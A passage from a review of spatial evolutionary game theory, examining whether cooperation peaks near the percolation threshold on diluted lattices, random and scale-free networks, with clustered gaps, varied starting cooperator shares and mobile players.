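| Myopic | Prisoner's dilemma | Close to 0 | Wang and colleagues |
| Myopic | Snowdrift | No clear peak | Wang and colleagues |
| Myopic | Stag hunt | 1 if the cost ratio is below 0.5, close to 0 if above | Wang and colleagues |

Comparing the Fermi rule with myopic updating isolates the effect of copying, because Wang and colleagues used the same noise and formula for both rules and changed only what players compare. The effect of chance is harder to isolate. At b = 1.05, the best density is 1 under imitate-the-best and 0.85 under the replicator rule, but players consult all their neighbours under imitate-the-best and only one under the replicator rule. Wang and colleagues' random version of imitate-the-best keeps the number of neighbours the same, but it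 introduces missed opportunities and irrational choices together, so it doesn't separate their effects.

The Fermi and replicator rules differ both in whether players ever copy a worse earner and in how strongly players react to small differences in earnings. At b = 1.05, a player who compares itself with a neighbour earning 0.05 more copies that neighbour with probability 0.62 under the Fermi rule (at a noise of 0.1) and 0.01 under the replicator rule. The forced switches are a better test than comparing the two rules because they change only one thing, though a player who switches at random is not necessarily copying anyone. A closer test would let players under the replicator rule copy a worse-earning neighbour with a small fixed probability, and gradually raise it from zero to find the smallest value that moves the peak from 0.85 to the threshold.

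## Does the result hold on other networks and for other patterns of gaps?

Wang and colleagues write that a network's percolation threshold is enough to predict its best density for public goods games. Their evidence for the two kinds of game comes from four lattices with randomly placed vacancies. The prediction is less accurate on random graphs, where cooperation peaks at a density well above the threshold, and it is very unlikely to work on networks where a few players have very many links. Even on the square lattice, two populations with the same density can end up with very different strategies if their gaps form different patterns.

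### Fixed and changing gaps

Peng and Li removed links instead of players from a square lattice and found that cooperation peaked at or just above the bond threshold of 0.5. Lin, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Spatial evolutionary game with bond dilution*, also removed links from a square lattice, in both the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. In one version the same links stayed missing throughout the run (quenched dilution), and in the other the missing links changed during the game (annealed dilution).

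With fixed gaps, Lin and colleagues found a transition at a share of remaining links above 0.5. Near that point, the quantity they tracked followed a power law, as many quantities do near a percolation threshold. They describe a dynamical transition, a change in how the strategies evolve over time, which need not coincide with a peak in f_C, so their result is compatible with Peng and Li's. Their result also resembles what Vainstein and Arenzon found under the imitate-the-best rule, where the borders between strategies began to move at a density of 0.95, far above the site threshold.

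The difference between fixed and changing gaps matters because a percolation threshold describes a fixed network. Suppose 40 per cent of the links are open, with a new random set each round. The lattice is split into separate clusters at any moment, but any given link has a 99 per cent chance of opening at least once in ten rounds, so a strategy can eventually reach every part of the lattice. With fixed gaps, cooperators can never reach a separate cluster that defectors have taken over. So if the threshold matters because crossing it lets strategies spread, it should matter much less when gaps change quickly.

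### Random graphs

In a random graph, any two players are linked with the same small probability, and the number of links per player varies around an average. Li and colleagues give the percolation threshold as 1 divided by that average, for both site and bond percolation.

Emptying places at random on such a graph leaves another random graph with fewer links per player. If players average 10 links on the full graph and half of the places are vacant, the remaining players average 5. The average number of links can therefore stand in for density, and the threshold is always at an average of 1.

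According to Peng and Li, Tang and colleagues found that cooperation on random graphs peaks at a large average number of links per player, which depends on the temptation, and that no cooperators survive when the average is 1. The second finding can only be true of the largest cluster, because 37 per cent of players in the whole graph would have no neighbours, and half of those would go on cooperating. The threshold on random graphs is an average of 1, so if the best average were 4, the best density would be four times the threshold. On the square lattice, the peak in the public goods game is only about 5 per cent above the threshold there.

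Part of the reason is that large clusters form more gradually on a random graph. If players have c links on average, the share S of players in the largest cluster satisfies

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

On a random graph 5 per cent above the threshold, where players have an average of c = 1.05 links, the largest cluster holds only about 9 per cent of the players. On the square lattice, it holds 92 per cent at a similar distance above the threshold. A random graph reaches 92 per cent when players have an average of 2.7 links, which is 2.7 times the threshold. So even if cooperation depended only on connecting most of the players, it would not peak just above the threshold on a random graph.

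Peng and Li propose the other reason, which is that a random graph at its threshold has no compact groups in which cooperators can support each other. A large random graph with an average of c links per player is expected to contain c³/6 triangles and c⁴/8 four-player loops, however many players there are. At the threshold c is 1, so the entire graph has on average a sixth of a triangle and an eighth of a four-player loop. By contrast, a square lattice of 10,000 places at its site threshold has about 1,230 squares with a player at every corner.

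Without loops, a cluster of n players has only n − 1 links, so its members have slightly fewer than two neighbours each within the cluster, on average. If they all cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, they earn an average of slightly less than 2 each, compared with 2.67 in a three-by-three block on the square lattice. Adding links to a random graph creates few short loops but gives cooperators more partners, which may be why cooperation needs a larger average number of links on random graphs.

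Durán and Mulet's *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma in Random Graphs* used the imitate-the-best rule on a graph where every player had the same number of randomly chosen neighbours. At low temptations, cooperation was lowest when players had two neighbours and rose quickly when they had more. But having more neighbours narrowed the range of temptations in which cooperators did best. With k neighbours, that range ended at k/(k − 1), which is 1.5 for three neighbours, 1.33 for four and 1.11 for ten. Beyond that point, a defector with k − 1 cooperating neighbours earns more than a cooperator with k.

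When the temptation is between 4/3 and 3/2, strategies keep changing on a full square lattice but settle on Durán and Mulet's random graph, where each player also has four neighbours. They suspect that this is because the random graph lacks spatial structure. Vacancies would have no continuing changes to stop there, so the random graph probably would not have the square lattice's peak in cooperation at a density of 0.95.

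### Networks with hubs

Many real networks have hubs, which are players with far more links than most. In a scale-free network, the number of links per player follows a power law, so hubs are rare but can be extremely well connected. Li and colleagues give a formula for the percolation threshold of networks with few short loops:

p_c = ⟨k⟩ / (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)

Here ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links per node, and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the square of that number. Hubs greatly increase ⟨k²⟩. In many scale-free networks, ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network gets larger, so the threshold approaches zero.

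Such networks are a hard test for the percolation claim because, near a very low threshold, most players have no neighbours, so f_C has to stay fairly close to its starting value of 0.5. The table compares the square lattice with three invented networks averaging five links per player when full.

| Full network | Site threshold | Players with no neighbours at the threshold | Highest possible f_C at the threshold |
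|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice, 4 links each | 0.593 | 3% | 0.99 |
| Random links, exactly 5 each | 0.25 | 24% | 0.88 |
| Random graph, average of 5 links | 0.20 | 37% | 0.82 |
| 99% of players with 4 links, 1% with 104 | 0.042 | 83% | 0.58 |

On the last network, f_C could not exceed 0.58 at the threshold even if every player with a neighbour cooperated. Any higher density with f_C above 0.58 would therefore be better for cooperation than the threshold. Scale-free networks are known for high cooperation when full, so the best density is probably far from the threshold.

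In the same network, density can be a poor measure of how connected the players are. If only the hubs are missing, the density is still 0.99, but the other players have lost about a fifth of their links, and the threshold for thinning the rest of the network at random is 0.42, ten times as high as before. In simulations of two-player games on scale-free networks, cooperation was extremely robust when players were deleted at random, but declined quickly when the best-connected players were deleted first. Which players are missing can therefore matter more than how many. *Impact of link deletions on public cooperation in scale-free networks* (Jiang, Perc and colleagues, 2011) also targeted hubs, by deleting their links in a public goods game. That design tests how much cooperation depends on hubs, not whether it peaks at a particular density.

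Other studies have varied the average number of links without leaving places empty. In *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014), where cooperators started out rare, more links per player reduced cooperation when players compared total payoffs but increased it when they compared average payoffs per game. The density studies typically use total payoffs, which give hubs an advantage because hubs play more games. Any best density found on a scale-free network may therefore depend on how the simulation calculates payoffs.

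On small-world networks, where most links are local and a few are long-range shortcuts, adding links can raise or lower cooperation. *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on heterogeneous Newman-Watts small-world network* reports that more shortcuts increased cooperation at b = 1.1, but that cooperation would suffer if nearly all players were linked to each other. Peng and Li's diamond-shaped network also became highly cooperative when they kept its long-range links, which made it a small-world network. High cooperation is therefore possible without the sparse connections found near a percolation threshold.

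Erovenko and Broom (2023), in *The evolution of cooperation in a mobile population on random networks*, studied a public goods game whose players move around the network. They found that the shape of the network mattered only when players had few links. Above a certain average number of links, which varied between networks, the results matched those for a network in which everyone is linked to everyone else. If the same holds for players who don't move, percolation could matter only on sparsely connected networks.

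None of these results fully tests the claim. That would require emptying places at random on one of these networks, finding the density at which cooperation peaks and comparing it with the site threshold. Such tests appear to be rare. For networks with several layers, such as one for playing the game and another for passing on information, researchers would first have to decide which threshold to use, because players might form a spanning cluster in one layer but not in the other.

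### Clustered gaps

Real gaps are seldom scattered at random. A road or a patch of bare ground removes many neighbouring places at once. Zhang, Hadzibeganovic and Han (2025), in *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations*, left 30 per cent of a square lattice empty in every run and varied only the arrangement of the empty places. They measured clustering as the chance that a place next to an empty one is also empty. A random arrangement gives 0.3, the same as the share of empty places. Lower values mean the gaps are more evenly scattered, and higher values mean they form larger holes.

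The players had visible tags, such as colours, and played the snowdrift game. Altruists cooperated with everyone and egoists with no one. Ethnocentric players cooperated only with players who had the same tag, and cosmopolitan players only with players who had a different tag. Each player copied the highest earner next to them. The main simulations used 100 × 100 places and ran for at least 20,000 rounds.

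At a density of 0.7, with eight tags and a cost ratio of 0.1, altruists made up almost 90 per cent of the population when the gaps were scattered but nearly disappeared when the gaps were highly clustered.

Clustering also changes how many neighbours players have, because bunching the gaps together leaves fewer players beside them. If the clustering is q, the average share of occupied places next to a player is

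1 − (0.3/0.7) × (1 − q)

Multiplying this by four gives the average number of neighbours. The third column of the table shows the density at which a randomly emptied lattice would have the same average.

| Clustering of the gaps | Average neighbours per player | Equivalent random density | Altruists, with eight tags and a cost ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.61 | Almost 90% |
| 0.3 (random) | 2.8 | 0.70 | The most common strategy |
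| 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.83 | Coexist with ethnocentric players |
| 0.8 | 3.7 | 0.91 | Almost none |

Raising the clustering from 0.1 to 0.8 therefore increases the average number of neighbours as much as raising the density of a randomly emptied lattice from 0.61 to 0.91. This increase could explain at least part of the decline in altruists. This could be checked by simulating the most clustered lattice and a randomly emptied one at a density of 0.91. If altruists did equally badly on both, the number of neighbours would be a better predictor than either density or clustering.

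The decline of altruists also overstates the decline in cooperation, because ethnocentric players replaced them, and those with the same tag cooperate fully with each other. But with only two tags and a cost ratio of 0.9, clustering clearly reduced cooperation. Ethnocentric players dominated when gaps were scattered, and egoists took over when the clustering reached 0.8. At a cost ratio of 0.5, ethnocentric players were the most common at every level of clustering.

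Clustered gaps can favour cooperators. In *Effect of the spatial autocorrelation of empty sites*, Zhang, Wang and Hou (2016) used players without tags and the imitate-the-best rule. Highly clustered gaps helped cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, though the outcome depended strongly on the starting conditions. In the snowdrift game, the effect depended on the temptation to defect.

Clustering the gaps makes most players' surroundings more like a full lattice. Under this rule, clustering should therefore help cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma when the temptation is below 4/3 and harm them when it is above 3/2.

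Clustering the gaps probably also lowers the percolation threshold, as it does in the Ising model, so a population at a density of 0.7 may be further above its threshold when the gaps are clustered than when they are scattered. Being further above the threshold and having more neighbours would both make the lattice behave as if it were more crowded, so these experiments cannot separate the two effects. They do show that density alone does not determine which strategies win. Predictions must also account for how the gaps are arranged, because the standard threshold of 0.593 applies only when they are placed at random.

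### Fragmented habitats

In a related problem from ecology, gaps are places where an animal or plant can no longer live. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2010), in *The evolution of cooperation on fragmented landscapes*, treated the amount of lost habitat and how clustered it is as separate quantities. In their model, individuals play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, and a higher average payoff raises their birth rate. Offspring need a vacant, habitable place next to their parent. Habitable places can therefore also be empty, and the population density is a result of the model, not a setting.

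The prisoner's dilemma here has a cooperator pay a cost c to give its neighbour a benefit b. Rare cooperators can spread among defectors if

(share of cooperators among a cooperator's neighbours) × b > c

Only occupied places count as neighbours. With a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.36, for example, more than 36 per cent of a typical cooperator's neighbours must be cooperators. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule in biology, under which helping relatives can evolve if the benefit times relatedness exceeds the cost.

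When more habitat was lost, cooperators could invade even if cooperation had a higher cost. Scattering the same loss more widely had the same effect, especially when a lot of habitat was gone. Scattered gaps also helped altruists in the tagged snowdrift game, but the prisoner's dilemma results from 2016 disagree. The models differ in too many ways to identify the cause of the disagreement, since one has births and deaths while the other has players who copy the best earner and never die.

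In some cases, cooperators displaced all defectors just before habitat loss drove the whole population to extinction. Cooperation was then highest when the population could barely survive, rather than at an intermediate density. Percolation on a particular lattice cannot explain this, because the equations describe only pairs of adjacent places, not whether a cluster spans the landscape.

Two other models do have an intermediate optimum. In *Cooperation enhanced by habitat destruction in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2017), moderate habitat loss increased cooperation the most, while severe loss reduced it to zero. In *Empty Sites can Promote Altruistic Behavior* (Alizon and Taylor, 2008), which models a population divided into islands, altruists did best when an intermediate number of places on each island were empty. In this model, individuals who receive help have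 more offspring. Empty places give those offspring somewhere to live, so helping a neighbour only slightly increases competition for space.

The 2010 model also shows why a population's density may not reveal how cooperative it is. When cooperators and defectors coexisted, the population shrank much more slowly as habitat disappeared, and under some conditions it even grew. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to changes in the mix of strategies, which offset the habitat loss. Two landscapes could therefore support about the same number of individuals but have quite different shares of cooperators.

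## Does the starting share of cooperators matter as well?

Most of the simulations described so far start with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors and vary how many places hold players. Other simulations fill every place and vary the share of players who start as cooperators. Both methods change how many cooperators start on the lattice. To reduce that number, the first leaves more places empty, while the second replaces cooperators with defectors, which can exploit their neighbours.

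### When cooperators span a full lattice

In *Cooperation percolation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, Yang, Rong and Wang looked for the starting share of cooperators above which the surviving cooperators form one giant cluster. They used the weak prisoner's dilemma on full square lattices with sides of 100 to 1,600 places. Players followed the imitate-the-best rule and updated one at a time. For each lattice size, they plotted a statistic of the largest cluster's size against the starting share, and they took the share at which the curves crossed as the threshold.

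| Temptation (b) | Starting share needed for a giant cooperator cluster | Where the spread of a single defector can stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4/3 | 0.7551 | At a pair of defectors |
| 4/3 to 3/2 | 1 | Nowhere |
| 3/2 to 2 | 0.9553 | At a two-by-two block of defectors |
| Above 2 | 1 | Nowhere |

A threshold of 1 means that even one defector can prevent a giant cluster. Oddly, this happens at temptations between 4/3 and 3/2 but not at those just above 3/2. The last column gives a possible reason, which follows from comparing incomes.

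A lone defector among cooperators earns 4b, more than anyone else, so the first neighbour to update copies it. Each defector in the resulting pair has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b. If b is below 4/3, cooperators further out earn more than this, with a payoff of 4, so the cooperators around the pair keep cooperating.

If b is above 4/3, the pair of defectors goes on converting its neighbours. A two-by-two block of defectors can stop the spread if b is below 2, because each defector in it has only two cooperating neighbours and earns 2b, which is less than 4. But the cooperators touching the block earn 3, so if b is below 3/2, a defector in the block earns less than they do and switches to cooperation. The two defectors beside it then have three cooperating neighbours each, and the spread begins again. Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein, in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial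 Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived the same limits of 4/3 and 3/2 for players who all update at the same time.

Even the lowest threshold, 0.7551, is well above the site percolation threshold of 0.593. At a starting share of 0.7, the cooperators span the lattice before anyone has played, and defectors then break up their cluster. Yet more than half of the players cooperate at 0.7551, where the giant cluster is only beginning to form. Cooperation can therefore be common even when no cluster of cooperators spans the lattice.

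### Two kinds of percolation

Physicists classify percolation models by how clusters behave at the threshold. At that point, the largest cluster's share of the lattice is proportional to the number of places raised to a small negative power, so it shrinks as the lattice grows. For ordinary site percolation, where each place is filled independently at random, the power is −0.052. Yang, Rong and Wang measured −0.051 for b between 1 and 4/3.

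For b between 3/2 and 2 they measured −0.082, close to the −0.084 of a different model, invasion percolation with trapping. *Loopless non-trapping invasion percolation model for fracking* (Norris, Turcotte and Rundle, 2014) describes this model. Water enters a rock full of oil, and at each step it pushes through the weakest passage it can reach. Once water has surrounded a pocket of oil, the oil is trapped, and the water cannot enter because oil hardly compresses.

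The two powers differ only slightly. Between a lattice of 10,000 places and one of 2.56 million, the largest cluster's share would fall by 25 per cent in ordinary percolation and by 37 per cent with trapping. A slightly low estimate of the threshold would also make the share fall faster. The researchers' second measure, how much the largest cluster varies between runs, gave a power of 0.856, between 0.832 for the trapping model and 0.896 for ordinary percolation.

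Li and colleagues' review describes a later, more exhaustive simulation in which all these ranges of b fell in the class of ordinary percolation, including on triangular and honeycomb lattices. Researchers also disagree about whether trapping creates a separate class. *The Parallel Complexity of Growth Models* states that it does not, while Norris and colleagues cite a measurement on the square lattice that differs clearly from ordinary percolation. The trapping result is therefore doubtful, but the threshold values do not depend on it.

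### A threshold or a peak?

For b below 4/3, Yang, Rong and Wang's curves show both the final cooperation level and the size of the largest cooperator cluster rising towards 1 as the starting share of cooperators rises. Starting with more cooperators does not reduce cooperation in this range, so the starting share has a threshold rather than a peak. Adding players, by contrast, can reduce cooperation once the lattice is dense enough.

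However, the two results were obtained at different values of the temptation b. Under the imitate-the-best rule with b below 4/3, Vainstein and Arenzon found the most cooperation on a full lattice, so extra players do no harm there either. Their peak at a density of 0.95 appears only for b between 4/3 and 3/2. Yang, Rong and Wang report that in this range the final cooperation level stays far below 1 even when nearly everyone starts as a cooperator. For b between 3/2 and 2, they plot the size of the largest cluster but not the cooperation level.

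Starting with more cooperators can also reduce cooperation. Shigaki, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of Initial Fraction of Cooperators on Cooperative Behavior*, also used a full square lattice and the imitate-the-best rule, but their 10,000 players updated simultaneously. In a mild prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was highest when only about 15 per cent of the players started as cooperators. Defectors took over completely in most runs that started with fewer, while both strategies always survived in runs that started with more, though at a lower level of cooperation.

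Snapshots show that when cooperators started at 15 per cent of players, defectors quickly eliminated most of them, but the few remaining clusters had room to expand and eventually covered almost the whole lattice. When cooperators started at 85 per cent, many clusters survived the first rounds and then blocked each other's expansion, leaving defectors trapped between them.

The two studies may disagree because of the order in which players update, although their payoffs also differ. In the weak prisoner's dilemma with b below 4/3, a two-by-two block of cooperators surrounded by defectors touches eight defectors, each of whom earns b and has a cooperating neighbor who earns 2. If all players update at once, all eight switch to cooperation and the block grows evenly. If they update one at a time, the first to switch gives the defector beside it a second cooperator to exploit. That defector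 now earns 2b, more than either of its cooperating neighbors, and keeps defecting for now. This uneven growth probably makes it harder for a few clusters to take over.

Schweitzer and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they had each player interact with more neighbours. They started runs with 50, 75 and 90 per cent cooperators. Starting with 50 per cent led to the most cooperation, about 95 per cent, but also carried the greatest risk that cooperators would die out in the first few rounds. In the ordinary four-neighbour game with the same payoffs, the starting share made little difference.

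### How many seeds, and what shape?

If a few clusters can repopulate a lattice, the outcome depends on how many suitable clusters survive the first rounds. Segovia-Martin's *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (January 2026) counts them. He ran the weak prisoner's dilemma 1,000 times at each level of temptation to defect, on a 100 × 100 lattice where players have eight neighbours and copy the highest earner. Half of the players started as cooperators, and each run lasted 100 rounds.

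A three-by-three block of cooperators stays the same size when the temptation, T, is between 5/3 and 8/3, and grows when T is lower. But cooperation collapsed before T reached 5/3. It fell from 43 per cent at T = 1.60 to 21 per cent at 1.65, and to about 0.02 per cent at 1.67.

The blocks could still grow, but from about T = 1.60 the less regular clusters, which had been the most common seeds, stopped growing. Segovia-Martin estimates that this cut the number of seeds that could grow about a hundredfold. Many of the remaining clusters were still growing when the runs ended, so longer runs might have shown more cooperation just below 5/3. Above 5/3, only complete rectangles of at least three places by three survived.

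He repeated the runs on random networks where everyone also had eight neighbours but short loops were rare, so compact blocks could not form. At high temptation, most of the surviving clusters were stars, such as one cooperator whose eight neighbours all cooperate. Complete stars rarely form, and only about 0.1 per cent of players cooperated at most temptations between 1.55 and 1.95.

Other cooperators nearby can also stop a seed from growing. According to *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a block of at least three by three cooperators is stable if it contains no defectors and has no "satellite" cooperators near its edges. At T = 1.5, a defector facing the middle of one side earns 4.5, less than the 5 earned by the cooperator there, so it switches. With one satellite on its other side, the defector earns 6, and the block stops growing there.

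This gives extra cooperators two opposite effects. If a share f₀ of the players start as cooperators, the probability that a given three-by-three block contains only cooperators and that all 16 places around it hold defectors is

f₀⁹ × (1 − f₀)¹⁶

This is highest at f₀ = 0.36, where it is 2.7 times its value at 0.5. At 0.8 it is almost zero, because satellites are nearly everywhere. The formula is only a guide to the best starting share. At f₀ = 0.5 it gives about three such blocks in 10,000 runs, but the cooperators left at T = 1.67 amount to roughly one block in every four runs, so most blocks must form during the first rounds.

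Segovia-Martin always started with 50 per cent cooperators, so his study does not directly test the effect of the starting share. In one example from *Evolutionary games and spatial periodicity* (2022), which started with 5 per cent cooperators, three separate clusters of cooperators survived. They never collided or spread, and from the fourth round on they cycled through the same few patterns.

### The best density depends on the starting share

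Vainstein and Arenzon varied both the density of players and the starting share of cooperators, using the imitate-the-best rule on a thinned square lattice with b = 1.4. When fewer than about 54 per cent of the players started as cooperators, cooperation was highest at a density of about 0.95. Above that share, cooperation was highest at the lowest possible density.

The figure of 54 per cent is the cooperation level at the peak. On a nearly empty lattice, the cooperation level equals the starting share. At a density just below 0.95, the borders between cooperators and defectors begin to move, which removes the effect of the starting share, and cooperation reaches about 54 per cent from every starting share tested. A population that starts with 70 per cent cooperators therefore ends up with less cooperation at that density than on a nearly empty lattice.

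The same comparison affects the peaks found under the Fermi rule. If a mixed pair always ends as two defectors, the cooperation level on a sparse square lattice is approximately

f_C ≈ f₀ − 4ρ × f₀ × (1 − f₀)

With an even start this is ½ − ρ, as before. With 90 per cent cooperators at the start, it is 0.9 − 0.36ρ, so the curve begins much higher and falls more slowly. A peak near the percolation threshold would then have to exceed 0.9, rather than ½, to be the highest point, so such a peak is easier to find with an even start. Measuring cooperation only among players with neighbours would not fully remove the effect of the starting share, because pairs that start as two cooperators also stay that way.

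The results at b = 1.4 also show how differently vacancies and defectors act. On a full lattice, a single defector can split up the cooperators, whereas leaving 5 per cent of the places empty helps them. (The density of 0.95 and Yang, Rong and Wang's threshold of 0.9553 are unrelated. One is a share of places that hold players, the other is a share of players who start as cooperators, and they apply to different temptations.)

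### When the start stops mattering

Wang and colleagues found that the starting share of cooperators no longer mattered above a density of 0.2 when players used the slightly random version of imitate-the-best. For the Fermi rule, they say only that this happens at "larger" densities.

Neither statement can be exactly true of the starting share on a sparse lattice, because players without neighbours never change strategy. If a higher starting share does not reduce cooperation among the other players, the final cooperation levels of populations that start with 20 and 80 per cent cooperators must differ by at least the amount due to these isolated players.

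| Density ρ | Players with no neighbours | Minimum difference in f_C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 41% | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 24% | 0.14 |
| 0.59 | 3% | 0.02 |

The difference becomes negligible only around the percolation threshold. Above it, most players belong to one large cluster. If noise keeps both strategies alive there, the population's later state can stop depending on how it started. *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2026) shows such a lasting mixture in a prisoner's dilemma with Fermi-type copying, on a full lattice of 10,000 sites. The mixture arose both from a random start and from a single central cluster of cooperators.

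The starting share matters more when either strategy can take over completely, as in the stag hunt. In a large, randomly mixing population, cooperators win if their starting share is above the cost ratio and lose if it is below. Lattices can weaken this dependence. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008) compared starting shares of one-third, one-half and two-thirds on a full lattice with eight neighbours per player. Under the replicator rule, the starting share changed the payoffs at which the population tipped from cooperation to defection. Under imitate-the-best it did not, because all three starts contained the few small clusters that cooperators needed. Wang and colleagues found that everyone cooperates in the stag hunt above the percolation threshold, but they started with half the players cooperating, and the result might not hold for lower starting shares.

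Even in the prisoner's dilemma under the Fermi rule, the starting share can have lasting effects if early success changes the network. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' *Evolution of interactions and cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2011), players on a full square lattice gained extra links over time, and high earners were the most likely to receive them. Cooperators took over completely across a wider range of temptations when they started at 60 per cent than at 20 or 80 per cent. The researchers suggest that defectors do well early when there are many cooperators to exploit, but they don't consider this explanation settled.

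## What happens when players can move or decline to play?

When players on a thinned lattice can move into empty sites, strategies can spread even if no cluster spans the lattice. Defectors can reach isolated cooperators, and cooperators can win back separate clusters that defectors have taken over. Movement can also break up groups of cooperators. In some models with movement, the percolation threshold is still roughly the lowest density at which cooperators survive, while in others cooperation does best at a density of 0.3 or less.

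### Random steps

*Does mobility decrease cooperation?* (Vainstein, Silva and Arenzon, 2007) starts with fixed players who use the imitate-the-best rule on a square lattice with b = 1.4. Their cooperation peaks at a density of about 0.95. The paper then lets players move. In each round, everyone plays, copies the best earner nearby and then picks one of the four adjacent places at random. If that place is empty, the player moves there with probability m, the mobility.

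When mobility (m) was 0.1, cooperation peaked at a density of about 0.75 and was higher than among fixed players over a broad range of densities. At m = 1, it never exceeded the level among fixed players and was highest on a full lattice, where nobody can move. The useful range of mobility can be narrow. At a density of 0.7, where only 20 per cent of fixed players cooperate, very slow movement gave the best results, but cooperators died out when m was above about 0.33.

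The peak probably moves from 0.95 to 0.75 because movement frees borders that vacancies would otherwise hold in place, so cooperators can recover what they lost in the first rounds. Noise in copying has a similar effect. But Sicardi and colleagues warn against treating the two as equivalent, because movement greatly changes the outcome of the snowdrift game on a lattice, while noise had made little difference.

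Movement also changes the outcome at low densities. When players are fixed, f_C approaches 0.5, the starting share of cooperators, as the lattice empties. When players move, defectors eventually find the isolated cooperators, and f_C drops to zero below a minimum density. A peak at an intermediate density can therefore be the highest point of the curve even if it is below the starting share.

The minimum density rises with mobility. In their later study, Vainstein and Arenzon found that this minimum seems to approach the site percolation threshold, 0.59, as m approaches zero. They traced the transition at m = 0.01 mainly to three kinds of encounter.

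| Cooperator's cooperating neighbours | Defector's cooperating neighbours | Incomes, cooperator and defector | Who switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 and 1.4 | The defector |
| 1 | 2 | 1 and 2.8 | The cooperator |
| 0 | 1 | 0 and 1.4 | The cooperator |

The last row describes a cooperator that has moved away from its group and met a defector. When Vainstein and Arenzon subtracted the frequency of the two losing encounters from that of the winning one, the result changed from negative to positive at a density of 0.56, slightly below the actual transition because the calculation leaves out rarer encounters.

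This link to percolation concerns the density at which cooperation first survives, not the density at which it peaks. The link also depends on the temptation to defect, b. When b is smaller, groups of cooperators can survive below the threshold even when players move.

### Why the order of events matters

In the model just described, players move after copying. Vainstein, Silva and Arenzon also tried letting them move between playing and copying. In that version, players arrive at their new place with the income they earned at the old one, and their new neighbours compare incomes with them before playing against them.

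Suppose two cooperators are next to each other and a defector is alone nearby. One cooperator jumps to a place beside the defector, leaving its partner behind. With b = 1.4, whether that cooperator or the defector switches strategy depends on the order of events.

| Step | Moving after copying | Moving between playing and copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cooperator jumps beside the defector | The cooperator earns 1 from its partner, and the defector earns 0 |
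| 2 | They play, and the cooperator earns 0 and the defector 1.4 | The cooperator jumps beside the defector, still holding its 1 |
| 3 | The cooperator copies the defector | The defector copies the cooperator |

So the same jump removes a cooperator from the population in one version and adds one in the other. The effect on the whole population is just as large. When players moved between playing and copying, with m = 1 and b = 1.4, cooperators took over completely at densities between about 0.18 and 0.73. Defectors took over below that range, and both strategies survived above it.

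No cluster comes close to spanning the lattice at a density of 0.18. If players are placed at random, 45 per cent of them have no neighbours, and Vainstein and Arenzon found that single players and pairs were the most common clusters. They explain the lower limit by comparing the encounter in the table with the reverse case. There, a defector who has just earned 1.4 from one cooperator jumps beside another, who was alone and earned nothing, and the second cooperator then copies the defector.

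If strategies were unrelated to position, the two encounters would be equally common, because cooperators and defectors would be equally likely to have just left a cooperator. Cooperators therefore gain from these encounters only if they are already more clustered than chance would produce. In the simulations, the balance between the two encounters shifted to favour cooperators at about the density where cooperation jumped from zero to 100 per cent. Larger clusters become more common as density rises, and they help pairs of cooperators survive.

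The upper limit arises because, near a density of 0.73, a defector can more easily have three cooperating neighbours and earn 4.2, which is more than a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns. Fewer vacancies also remain to hold borders in place. Jumping has little to do with this limit. Vainstein and Arenzon compare the decline in cooperation to the one among fixed players, though it starts at a lower density when players move because movement loosens the borders further.

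More movement can therefore help cooperators in this version. At a density of 0.24, the population went from all defectors to all cooperators as m increased. Two neighbouring cooperators could not take over a population of defectors when players were fixed, but they could when players moved, and they were more likely to succeed the more mobile the players were.

Neither order is correct in general. Vainstein and Arenzon point out that the order matters when players move about as often as they copy. If they move much less often, the population should behave almost as if it were fixed, and if they move much more often, it should approach random mixing where there is enough space. A simulation study that reports a best density for moving players needs to state both the mobility and the order of events.

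### Random movement in other games

Sicardi and colleagues repeated the comparison with other values of S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, while keeping T = 1.4. When players moved after copying, the results did not depend on S between −0.2 and 0.13. When S was below −0.2, cooperators died out at every density if players moved at all.

Cooperation was much more robust when players moved before copying. At a density of 0.5, all or nearly all players could end up cooperating even at S = −2.5. A cooperator whose only neighbour also cooperated earns 1, however low S is, and keeps that income when it moves. This helps to explain why cooperation survived such severe losses.

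Movement helps cooperation more in the snowdrift game than in the prisoner's dilemma. When players moved after copying, with m = 1, cooperators survived at a density of 0.3 only if S was above 0.7, but at a density of 0.5 they could take over the whole population when S was high. On crowded lattices, cooperation often stayed below the level expected in a randomly mixed population. Intermediate densities were therefore the favourable ones for this game.

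In the stag hunt, with T = 0.9 and m = 1, cooperation rose steadily with density, so there was no intermediate peak. Without movement, cooperation fell as density rose when S was very low. Movement can therefore reverse the effect of density as well as shift the peak.

Players can move even on a full lattice, by swapping places. Champagne-Ruel, Zakaib-Bernier and Charbonneau (2024), in *Diffusion and pattern formation in spatial games*, found that such swaps could also help cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When players move on a partly empty lattice, part of the benefit may therefore come from the movement itself rather than the lower density.

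### Movement in continuous space

In the continuous-space model that Vainstein and colleagues studied in 2014, each player is a disc with a solid core that no other player can enter. The important quantity is the interaction distance divided by the typical spacing between players. Adding players to the same area reduces the spacing, so the ratio increases with density.

Cooperation first appeared when the interaction distance was about equal to the spacing between players, which is also when a spanning network of contacts formed. At shorter distances, cooperators died out at every speed of movement. At very large distances, everyone interacts with nearly everyone else, and defectors take over. Cooperation therefore needs an intermediate number of contacts, but the percolation threshold is again the start of the favourable range, not its best point.

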